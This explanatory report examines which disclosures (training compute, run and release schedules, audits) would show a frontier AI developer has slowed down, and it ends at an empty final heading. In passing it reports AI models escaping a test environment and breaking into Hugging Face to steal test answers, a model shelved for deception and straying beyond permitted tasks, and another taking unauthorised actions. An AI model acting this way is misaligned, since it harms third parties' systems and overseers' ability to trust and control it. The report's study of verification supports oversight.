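# Which disclosures would show that a frontier AI developer has slowed down

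## What counts as slowing down, and what counts as evidence of it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. In 2026, as AI systems did a growing share of the work of building new AI systems, staff at these companies began to say publicly that the field might have to slow down. This became known as *pacing*, which means deliberately delaying when AI of a given capability exists, without necessarily stopping.

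A developer considering whether to slow down worries that if its rivals don't, it will lose ground and somebody else will build the dangerous systems anyway. So it wants to know whether its rivals have slowed too. Much of what it can learn comes from what they choose to disclose, such as the computing power they use, the timing of their training runs, their test results and their staffing. Some of these disclosures would help it judge whether a rival had slowed, but others would look much the same either way.

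### Why developers want proof from one another

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each would also have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. If such a system existed, they expected Anthropic would slow down or pause along with the others. They conceded that one company could pause on its own immediately, but said this would mostly change which company was ahead.

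They also expected checking to be harder than in earlier arms control, because a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo, the inputs have many ordinary uses, and a company that quietly carries on while others pause could take the lead. They cited as a precedent the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap a class of missiles, and noted that such regimes took decades to build. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) considered even this too hopeful. He pointed out that Anthropic had never mentioned China, and he considers a global pause out of reach without it.

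On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world deliberately slow automated AI development. They said no such tools existed yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they did not want a pause but did want the option of slowing later, backed by a third party.

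A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' resulting situation to a game theory puzzle in which both players would do better if both cooperated, yet each has a reason to defect whatever the other does. The usual solution is to let each player see what the other is doing and respond to it, which is roughly what the signatories were asking for.

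In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that developers must go beyond preparation and slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it had become good at building more AI. The second was that at Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet.

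Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of that time. They can learn a great deal from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to persuade authoritarian countries to join.

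Pacing, as Amodei uses the term, "does not mean halting model training". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he wants to slow down. His position differs from his company's June paper, which set out the conditions for a pause. A rival could slow down as Amodei asks without meeting those conditions. It could also appear to pause by cancelling a training run while its capabilities kept improving at the same rate.

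### The inputs to AI progress

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, names three main drivers of AI progress: compute, algorithms and data. Compute is computing power, measured either as a stock of chips or as an amount of work, in chip-hours or arithmetic operations (FLOP). Algorithms are the methods a developer uses to turn compute and data into a model. Developers combine all three in a training run, one continuous job that produces or improves a model, with pre-training first and post-training after it. Scher's main point about these drivers is that if only compute were controlled, progress could continue through algorithms and data.

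Labour also belongs on the list, because it produces better algorithms and data. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people do research that matters to the frontier. AI does a growing share of the work. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, and a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI labour complicates the accounting because it runs on chips. A developer now uses compute both to train the next model and to do part of the research on how to train it.

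Researchers combine compute and methods into one quantity, effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual definition:

effective compute = physical training compute × efficiency of the methods, relative to a base year

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations in the base year. A year later it trains another with the same number of operations, but its methods now need half the compute for the same result. Its effective compute is therefore 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the new model is about as good as one trained with that many operations under the old methods. Anyone who saw only the physical compute figure would conclude that nothing had changed.

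*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the efficiency term as a function f(C): if an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new method needs C/f(C). The term depends on C because some improvements help more in large runs than in small ones. In the paper's experiments, as Epoch AI reports them, the modern transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

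The size of this term matters a great deal for judging a slowdown. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), physical training compute grows four to five times a year and effective compute from pre-training grows more than ten times. Dividing the second figure by the first implies that better methods at least double effective compute each year, so a company could freeze its physical training compute and still get that doubling. The gain would probably be smaller for a company that really had stopped building bigger runs, since some of the measured gain comes from using known methods at larger scale, but there is no good reason to think it would be zero.

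### Four things "slowed" can mean

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that everyone talks about pacing and no one knows what it means in practice. Part of the trouble is that "slowed" has at least four meanings: a company may start fewer large training runs, it may release its models later, its models may gain capability more slowly, or it may take longer to reach a dangerous level of capability.

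Training runs are the easiest of these to count, but pausing one may do little to delay dangerous capabilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the Hugging Face breach forced his company to pause its model training. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled a six-week delay to a pre-training run while the company's other research continues. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that this delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. This is one group's model, and Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, but even a figure several times larger would be much less than six weeks.

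Release dates are a worse guide because developers use their models before customers get them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff on how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not reveal to the public until April 7. One of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that the company said it had never meant to release. If either company had delayed its releases for a year, its researchers could have kept using the new models in the meantime.

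Amodei wants to lower the rate of capability gain, which is closer to what people fear. This rate is also harder to observe, because someone has to measure capability repeatedly, in both the company's internal models and those it sells, with tests that stay informative as the models improve.

That leaves the time before a company could reach a dangerous level. The AI Futures Project defines pacing in terms of this time. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives the definition as intervening to delay when AIs of a given capability level are developed. Amodei's "extra year or two" is the same kind of quantity. A rival most needs to know when a company could reach a dangerous level, but nobody can observe that date because it is in the future.

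A company can stop improving altogether this month and still reach the dangerous level almost on schedule, because its stock of chips keeps growing during the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) contains a simple way to calculate the effect. If a company's compute grows at a steady rate γ, the research capacity it has accumulated by time t is proportional to e^(γt) − 1. A pause that starts at time z and lasts for a time δ reduces that capacity by e^(γ(z+δ)) − e^(γz), in the same units.

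In an invented example, a company's compute quadruples every year and the company pauses research for six months from today. Its compute doubles during those months, so it gives up 2 − 1 = 1 unit of research capacity. A milestone that was one year away needs 4 − 1 = 3 units. With the pause, the company reaches 3 units after just under fourteen months, about two months late. A milestone that was two years away needs 15 units and arrives only about sixteen days late. This assumes that the company kept adding chips during the pause and afterwards put the same share of them into research as before. A company that stopped buying chips would lose more time.

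A rival that wants to know whether it is safe to slow down should therefore care about the date and treat runs, releases and measured rates as clues to it.

### Three kinds of pause

The mildest form of pause stops only large training runs. Small experiments, work on data, the development of new methods, and the AI labour that supports them all continue. Much of this work needs few chips. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed around half of those innovations on the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Unused improvements then accumulate during the pause. Lifland calls this a software overhang, and warns that capabilities could jump when large runs resume, or that someone could steal the improvements in the meantime.

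A cap on all research compute goes further, because it restrains small experiments and AI researchers as well as large runs, all of which need chips. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, 2026) describes it as a limit on the percentage of a company's compute that may go to capabilities research, meaning all work that makes models more capable. In one version, from *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), at least 70% of a company's compute would serve outside customers and at least 25% would go to safety research that the company publishes, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The same paper also describes the extreme case, a temporary pause in which every chip serves customers.

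Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration driven by AI that does AI research) by about a year. This is also a rough estimate from the AI Futures Project. But a percentage cap doesn't limit the total amount of compute. If a company doubles its stock of chips, 15% of the new stock is as much compute as 30% of the old one.

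The most drastic pause would be to switch off the chips. This would be the simplest kind to check, because an inspector who knows a chip is idle doesn't have to work out whether it was being used for research or to serve customers. But it would also cut off every customer, which is why most proposals don't require it. Researchers could still think and write during the pause, and the chips would be ready to use the day it ended.

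*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rival countries that both keep to a pause while compute continues to grow. As the pause goes on, a country that cheated could turn a secret advance into a lead more quickly, leaving the other less time to respond. Deterring cheating then takes more monitoring, so evidence that was good enough in the first month of a pause may be too weak a year later, even if nobody has cheated.

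### When a disclosure is evidence

A rival's disclosure is evidence of slowing only if it would probably look different had the rival not slowed.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rival is as likely to have slowed as not, and it reports that it has begun no large training run this quarter. A company that had slowed could nearly always report this, say 95% of the time. A company that had not slowed could often report it too, say 60% of the time, because it might be doing small-scale research between large runs. Out of 100 companies of each kind, 95 that slowed and 60 that did not would make the report, so about 61% of the reports (95 of 155) would come from companies that had slowed. The report therefore raises the probability that the rival has slowed from 50% to only 61%, even though it sounds close to conclusive.

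Now take a different report, one that 90% of the companies that slowed would make and only 10% of those that carried on. Out of 100 such reports, 90 come from companies that slowed, and the probability rises to 90%. Note that a company that has slowed is slightly *less* likely to make this report than the other one. The strength of the evidence lies in the ratio between the two percentages, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio:

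odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The ratio is about 1.6 for the weaker report, of no large run, and 9 for the stronger one. Even odds were also a generous starting point. If the incentive to continue in secret is as large as Anthropic believes, a cautious rival might start with a one-in-five chance that the developer has slowed down. The weaker report would raise that to 28% and the stronger one to 69%.

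Five weak reports, each with a ratio of 1.6, would together outweigh the single strong one if they were independent, but they seldom would be. A company that has moved its effort into small-scale research can truthfully report no large run for several months in a row, all for the same reason, so the later reports add almost nothing to the first.

A missing report can be stronger evidence than one that arrives, so a disclosure that gives little reassurance can still be a fair warning when it is missing. With the same invented figures, 5% of the companies that slowed down would fail to report that they had done no large run, compared with 40% of those that carried on. If everyone expects the report and a rival stays silent, the probability that it has slowed down falls from 50% to about 11%.

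The strength of the evidence also depends on the question. A report that the rival has stopped large training runs, if true, is very good evidence that it has stopped them, but weak evidence that it needs longer to reach a dangerous capability.

Disclosure means that a company says something about itself, which may or may not be true, while verification means that someone else can check it. Scher uses "verification" broadly, for any method that gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping to the agreed rules. Anthropic adds a lower standard, detectability, and thinks that even this will be much harder to reach for AI than it was for other technologies.

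Lifland divides the checking of a company's reports on its compute use into two tasks. An auditor has to confirm that the declared chips are doing what the company claims, and that there are no undeclared chips. The second task is harder in principle, because inspecting the declared chips, however carefully, can't rule out others.

Verification can make a disclosure much stronger by removing false reports. In the example of the large training run, though, the reports could all be true, because the 60% came from companies that really had begun no large run. Even if an auditor confirmed every report, the reader's estimate would still be 61%.

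## The computing power used in the largest training runs

A company that could learn only one number about a rival would probably choose the amount of compute used in the rival's largest training run. Laws in Europe and California already refer to this number, and outsiders have been estimating it for years. Training compute is the total number of operations that a company's chips perform to produce a model. People usually count only the final run, which produces the named model, and this causes a good deal of confusion.

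### Two ways to estimate training compute

When a company has published the size of its model and the amount of text it trained on, the estimate takes one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it reads. Each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per token when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training software works out how to correct the error. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, so only those count toward the total number of operations.

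The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives all the figures needed to estimate the computing power used to pre-train one model. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens).

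The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 54 days, or 2.664 million chip-hours (9.6 billion chip-seconds). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the chip's peak speed at about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit format that DeepSeek used for much of the work. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.45 × 10²⁵ operations. In practice they reach only a fraction of peak speed, called utilisation, because they spend part of their time waiting for data. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training, which gives between 2.2 × 10²⁴ and 5.1 × 10²⁴ operations. The first estimate falls inside that range, and the two methods agree if utilisation was about 23%.

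The hardware method is accurate only to within about a factor of two unless the company also discloses its utilisation. Still, having both methods makes a false figure harder to hide. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) includes a similar check using its own scaling formulas, which predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for the whole of DeepSeek-V3's training, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

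Most frontier developers publish neither set of inputs. When Epoch AI compiled a list of models that might exceed 10²⁵ operations, it used benchmark scores as one way to find candidates, and for several models the developers had released too little information to estimate compute directly. A list built this way helps little in finding a company whose compute fell while its models improved.

### Why the law refers to it

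Regulators set thresholds on training compute because a company can calculate it before a run, but can test capabilities only once there is a model to test. The chips also come through a narrow supply chain, and few companies can afford enough of them, so a high threshold exempts nearly everyone else. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Based on the trend at the time of its analysis, Epoch expected only around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

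*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main regulatory thresholds for training compute. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to carry out safety evaluations and adversarial testing. California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with penalties of up to $1 million. A US executive order also used 10²⁶ operations as its reporting threshold from October 2023 until January 2025.

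Several well-known models fall between the two thresholds. Rahman cites estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, and Meta's reported figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, so its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. The total would exceed that threshold if post-training used more than about 3% as many operations as pre-training.

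A fixed threshold also covers less and less as methods improve. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the small AI company matched DeepSeek-V4's largest base model, the version before post-training, with about 50 times fewer operations. The comparison measured how well the models predict unseen text and code, not how well they do useful work. But a fiftieth of DeepSeek's 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations is about 2 × 10²³, far below any threshold now in law.

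### GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with a smaller run

OpenAI used to increase training compute by around 100 times with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that GPT-5 broke this pattern and very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, the model just before it. This was an inference, because OpenAI had not published either figure. GPT-5 was still better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

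Epoch attributed this to post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers spent roughly 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then researchers found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, and increasing the compute spent on this was at least as useful as the same proportional increase in pre-training. In Epoch's rough example, a company that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same overall performance from $20 million and $2 million.

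OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as big as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks it didn't because this would have taken more experiments, data and time, and rivals such as Anthropic were already ahead in coding. If that is right, OpenAI made its final run smaller because it was in a hurry. Meanwhile, Epoch estimated that OpenAI's total spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so a rival would have been badly wrong to take the smaller run as a sign of restraint.

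Epoch also predicted that the dip wouldn't last, because post-training would soon take up so much of the budget that developers could increase it only by increasing the whole run. The prediction came true within a year. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra with its largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas.

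Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4, 2026, that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took much less. He attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026, in Chinese). He also thinks a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss some capable models. Since June, Anthropic has wanted regulators to use 10²⁵ for large developers, even though it expects this to cover more of its own models.

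backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that McCandlish's figure includes post-training and called it really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. If frontier models need so little, companies with too few chips to attract monitoring may soon be able to train dangerous ones. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. Nesov's point matters here, because a rival asking about the *largest* run is asking about exactly the models that the statement leaves open.

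### What the count of a final run leaves out

DeepSeek-V3 became famous for its low training cost, which DeepSeek put at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at a rental price of $2 an hour. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares those chip-hours with the 30.84 million, on better chips, used to train a version of Llama 3.1 that performed about as well or worse. DeepSeek's report stated plainly that the $5.576 million excluded earlier research and test experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, but some readers took it for the cost of developing the model.

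Denain and Wu have since estimated the typical size of that missing part by comparing the cost of companies' final training runs with their total spending on compute for research and development. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total for OpenAI in 2024. They made up 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, the total behind V3 would be between $25 million and $58 million. These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

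Post-training creates a different problem because it no longer looks like one run. For DeepSeek-V3, it took only 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, then trained a single model to imitate them all. The size of the largest job would therefore cover pre-training but not the specialists. Choosing settings also takes repeated runs. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an openly documented model, reports that for one stage of post-training its developers tried four learning rates, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That sweep used nearly 37,000 chip-hours, none of which would appear in a count of pre-training hours.

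When a company uses a large model to write training material for a smaller one, it is not settled whether the smaller model's compute figure should include the compute that went into the large one. Epoch raised this question about GPT-5. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from one of the company's R1 models, and V3's reported training cost of $5.576 million doesn't cover that model's training.

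A developer may also train on the outputs of another company's model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training on a stronger model's outputs can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities several times over, but the evidence is patchy. When developers trained Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the reduction in pre-training compute was severalfold on a test of graduate-level science but more than a hundredfold on one of mathematics, which suggests that a single benchmark can exaggerate the effect. Very small models also retain much less of the larger model's ability, and a company probably still needs its own large-scale trial-and-error training to get reasoning that holds up across many kinds of task. But even a threefold reduction would make a run's size a misleading guide to the resulting model's capabilities.

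### What outsiders can check today

Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has much better than they can tell what it does with them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) combines companies' statements about electrical power with financial filings, other firms' estimates and Epoch AI's own study of large data centres. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million, because it is hard to tell how Google divides its chips between its AI lab and everything else. Sales records alone would be a poorer guide, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware and Epoch AI estimates that the leading frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

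Rahman thinks a frontier-scale data centre is impossible to hide, because satellite images show its buildings and grid operators can see its power use. Better methods of training across many separate sites could weaken any check that depends on finding large ones. Finding a site also doesn't reveal its use. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the biggest site could complete more than 20 such runs every month. The site would look much the same in a satellite photograph if it spent the month serving customers.

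Settling whether a large training run took place requires examining the chips or the people who work with them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) think inspectors with access could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately, but that proving the counted chips are not doing a large training run "appears difficult". Their main proposal is for the data centre to keep a register of its jobs and for inspectors to check samples of it by rerunning parts of those jobs. The company then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. The reruns need a facility that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart think would be hard to achieve.

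The lower the threshold, the more of a site's computing time the inspectors must account for. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips that perform as DeepSeek's did. In 90 days it has 216 million chip-hours available, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 81 million of them. Inspectors can therefore rule out such a run by accounting for a little over 62% of the hours. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes only 8.1 million hours, so to rule that out they would have to account for more than 96%. The lower threshold that Anthropic favours would catch a larger number of capable models, but it would also make it much harder to prove that no run had exceeded it.

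In the RAND report *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale use of chips: security features built into the chips, devices that read the traffic between them, sensors that measure such things as power draw, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They treat satellite images only as a supplement. They expect that a determined party could get around the three hardware methods until researchers improve them substantially. The methods that rely on people are closest to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against loyal, well-briefed staff. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about whistleblowers and interviews, though they too think most of the methods they review need years of development.

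Both reports assume that the party under inspection is a state trying hard to cheat. A company that wants its rivals to believe it and opens its records to an auditor is easier to inspect. It could probably prove today how much computing power its declared runs used, but proving that it had no undeclared runs would still be hard.

### How much a smaller run would prove

Suppose the auditor proves to a rival that a company's largest training run this year used half as many operations as last year's. The company has given up some capability, since it could have used this year's methods at last year's scale. But if better methods still double effective compute each year, the new model will be about as good as the old one. The company also still has its chips, and if final runs take a tenth of its research compute, halving them frees another twentieth for experiments while the other nine-tenths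 stays in use as before.

A tenfold cut would be stronger evidence of a slowdown, because at the same rate of improvement it would take over three years to make up. Epoch doubts that companies with a tenth of the frontier's compute can fully compensate through cleverness and outputs borrowed from other models. But Epoch is comparing companies' total compute, and a company that cuts only its final training run keeps the rest. Reasoning techniques also gave developers a tenfold saving in pre-training compute in far less than three years. A tenfold cut would therefore be convincing only if it lasted and if the reported figure included post-training and the training of any model that supplied data.

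Baker and colleagues point out that even if a perfect audit confirmed that a developer trained a model with fewer than some number of operations, it wouldn't show that the limit achieves its purpose, which needs a separate argument. The purpose here is to delay dangerous capabilities, and GPT-5 and this year's Claude models are evidence that a company can advance without using record amounts of compute.

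A rise is easier to interpret, because a company that has slowed down has little reason to carry out its largest training run ever. A rival that learned of such a run, as everyone did with GPT-6 Astra, could be fairly sure that the company had not slowed down.

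## Delays to training runs and releases

A company that learns little from the size of a rival's training runs could look at their timing instead. A run schedule lists when each large training run starts and ends, and a release schedule lists when customers get the finished models. A release can come months after training ends, because companies test a model and add safeguards before they sell it. For example, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023.

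Training and release schedules can slip independently. A company can finish a run on time and then hold the model back, or start a run late and keep selling its current models. Its researchers can keep working in either case. A rival also needs both the planned and actual dates to measure a delay, and companies seldom publish the planned ones.

### OpenAI after GPT-4

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. At an MIT event in April, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He added that the company was doing other things on top of GPT-4.

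In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but by November he was telling the *Financial Times* that work on it was under way. In the seven months between the two statements, OpenAI gave GPT-4 the ability to interpret images and run code, released the image generator DALL·E 3, and released GPT-4 Turbo, which could read much longer documents for a third to a half of the price. GPT-5 didn't reach customers until August 2025. Almost a year before that, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a hard school mathematics exam, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o.

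Some of that work came after the period Altman was talking about, so it would be unfair to count o1 as something OpenAI built during a pause. But a rival who waited for a GPT-5 run as the sign of further progress would have missed most of it. Altman's statement was probably true, but it was weak evidence of restraint when he made it. OpenAI had released its flagship model a month earlier, and companies are often between large runs at that point, whether or not they mean to slow down.

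### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI delayed a model release in the autumn of 2026. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, but on September 28 Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

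Customers therefore waited about two to six weeks longer than planned, depending on which day in October OpenAI had in mind. The training schedule may not have changed, since OpenAI had already trained the model it shelved. Seven weeks is very little time to pre-train a new frontier model, so OpenAI probably either began most of the work on GPT-6.2 before the shelving or made it by repairing the shelved model. A rival who saw only the release dates couldn't tell which. Repairs would have taken some weeks away from other work, whereas if GPT-6.2 was already under way, OpenAI lost some sales but its research carried on as before.

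The episode is good evidence that an alignment test can stop a release at OpenAI, which is useful for competitors to know, but it shows little about how fast OpenAI's models are improving.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has delayed training twice in 2026. The first time, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions.

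Amodei announced the second delay on November 30, in his second essay on pacing. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next generation of models "by at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to bring the model's alignment and the security of its weights (its learned parameters) up to the higher standard it had decided these models required. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

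The delay is narrower than some headlines implied. It applies to pre-training but not to the rest of Anthropic's research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Customers will notice no change for now because the current models remain on sale, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). The start moves from an unspecified day in November to an unspecified day in January, with a minimum delay of six weeks, so the delay could be as long as thirteen weeks.

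Outsiders learned both the old start date and the new one from the same essay, after the old date had passed or nearly passed. A commenter called Archimedes asked whether the pause might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pre-training one set of models and planned to use the time and chips for post-training them anyway. Other commenters thought this unlikely. One expected an insider to blow the whistle on a fake pause, and another thought Amodei would be foolish to lose so much trust for such a small gain.

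These are decent reasons to believe that Amodei was telling the truth, but they don't fully answer Archimedes. A schedule can slip for several reasons at once. Amodei wrote that the delay was "primarily" for security and alignment, and that could be true even if the run would have started two or three weeks late anyway. Only someone who had seen the schedule in October could say how much of the delay was voluntary.

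### The AI Futures Project's takeoff model

The best-known estimate of what the six weeks will achieve comes from the AI Futures Project's takeoff model (*AI Futures Model*, 2025), which simulates how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. Its inputs are a company's compute, its human researchers, and estimates of AI's skill at writing code and its "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The model divides the compute in fixed shares among training, experiments and AI coders. It outputs dates for a series of milestones, including the Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make all human AI researchers obsolete, and, later, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

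Two relations do most of the work:

research effort = research taste × rate of useful experiments

growth of software efficiency S per unit of time = S^(1−β) × research effort

The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. With β above zero, a constant research effort produces slower and slower percentage gains. But a higher S also means more effective compute, which makes the AI better at coding and choosing experiments. This increases research effort and raises S again. Progress accelerates or slows depending on which effect is stronger.

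The model also assumes that compute grows along a fixed path and that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. The group says that only some of the model's parameters come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, wrote in the 2025 description that he trusted the model less to predict the speed of takeoff than its start date.

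Outside checks suggest he was right to be careful. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts, notes that the model's takeoff speed depends heavily on how quickly taste improves. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant in which one component of taste, the judgment of whether a good test result reflects real value, improves by 0.5 standard deviations a year. This variant reaches the expert-level milestone in February 2029, or in June 2027 if that component improves by three standard deviations a year, as in the original. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, uses 8 parameters where the AI Futures Project's model has 33. It puts near-total automation of AI research in late 2032, although METR made that forecast in February, before this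 year's acceleration.

The AI Futures Project has changed the model since 2025. It previously used the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete to estimate how much effective compute full coding automation requires. In August 2026 it switched to a method it prefers, which uses how much AI speeds up software engineers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In the next update, in November, all the forecasters came to expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

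A forecasting model can be wrong by years about a date and still be useful for comparing a future with a delay and one without, because many of its errors affect both. That is some reason, though not a strong one, to take its estimates of delay more seriously than its dates. The effect of a delay also depends on how fast research is accelerating when the delay comes.

### Why six weeks shrinks to a few days

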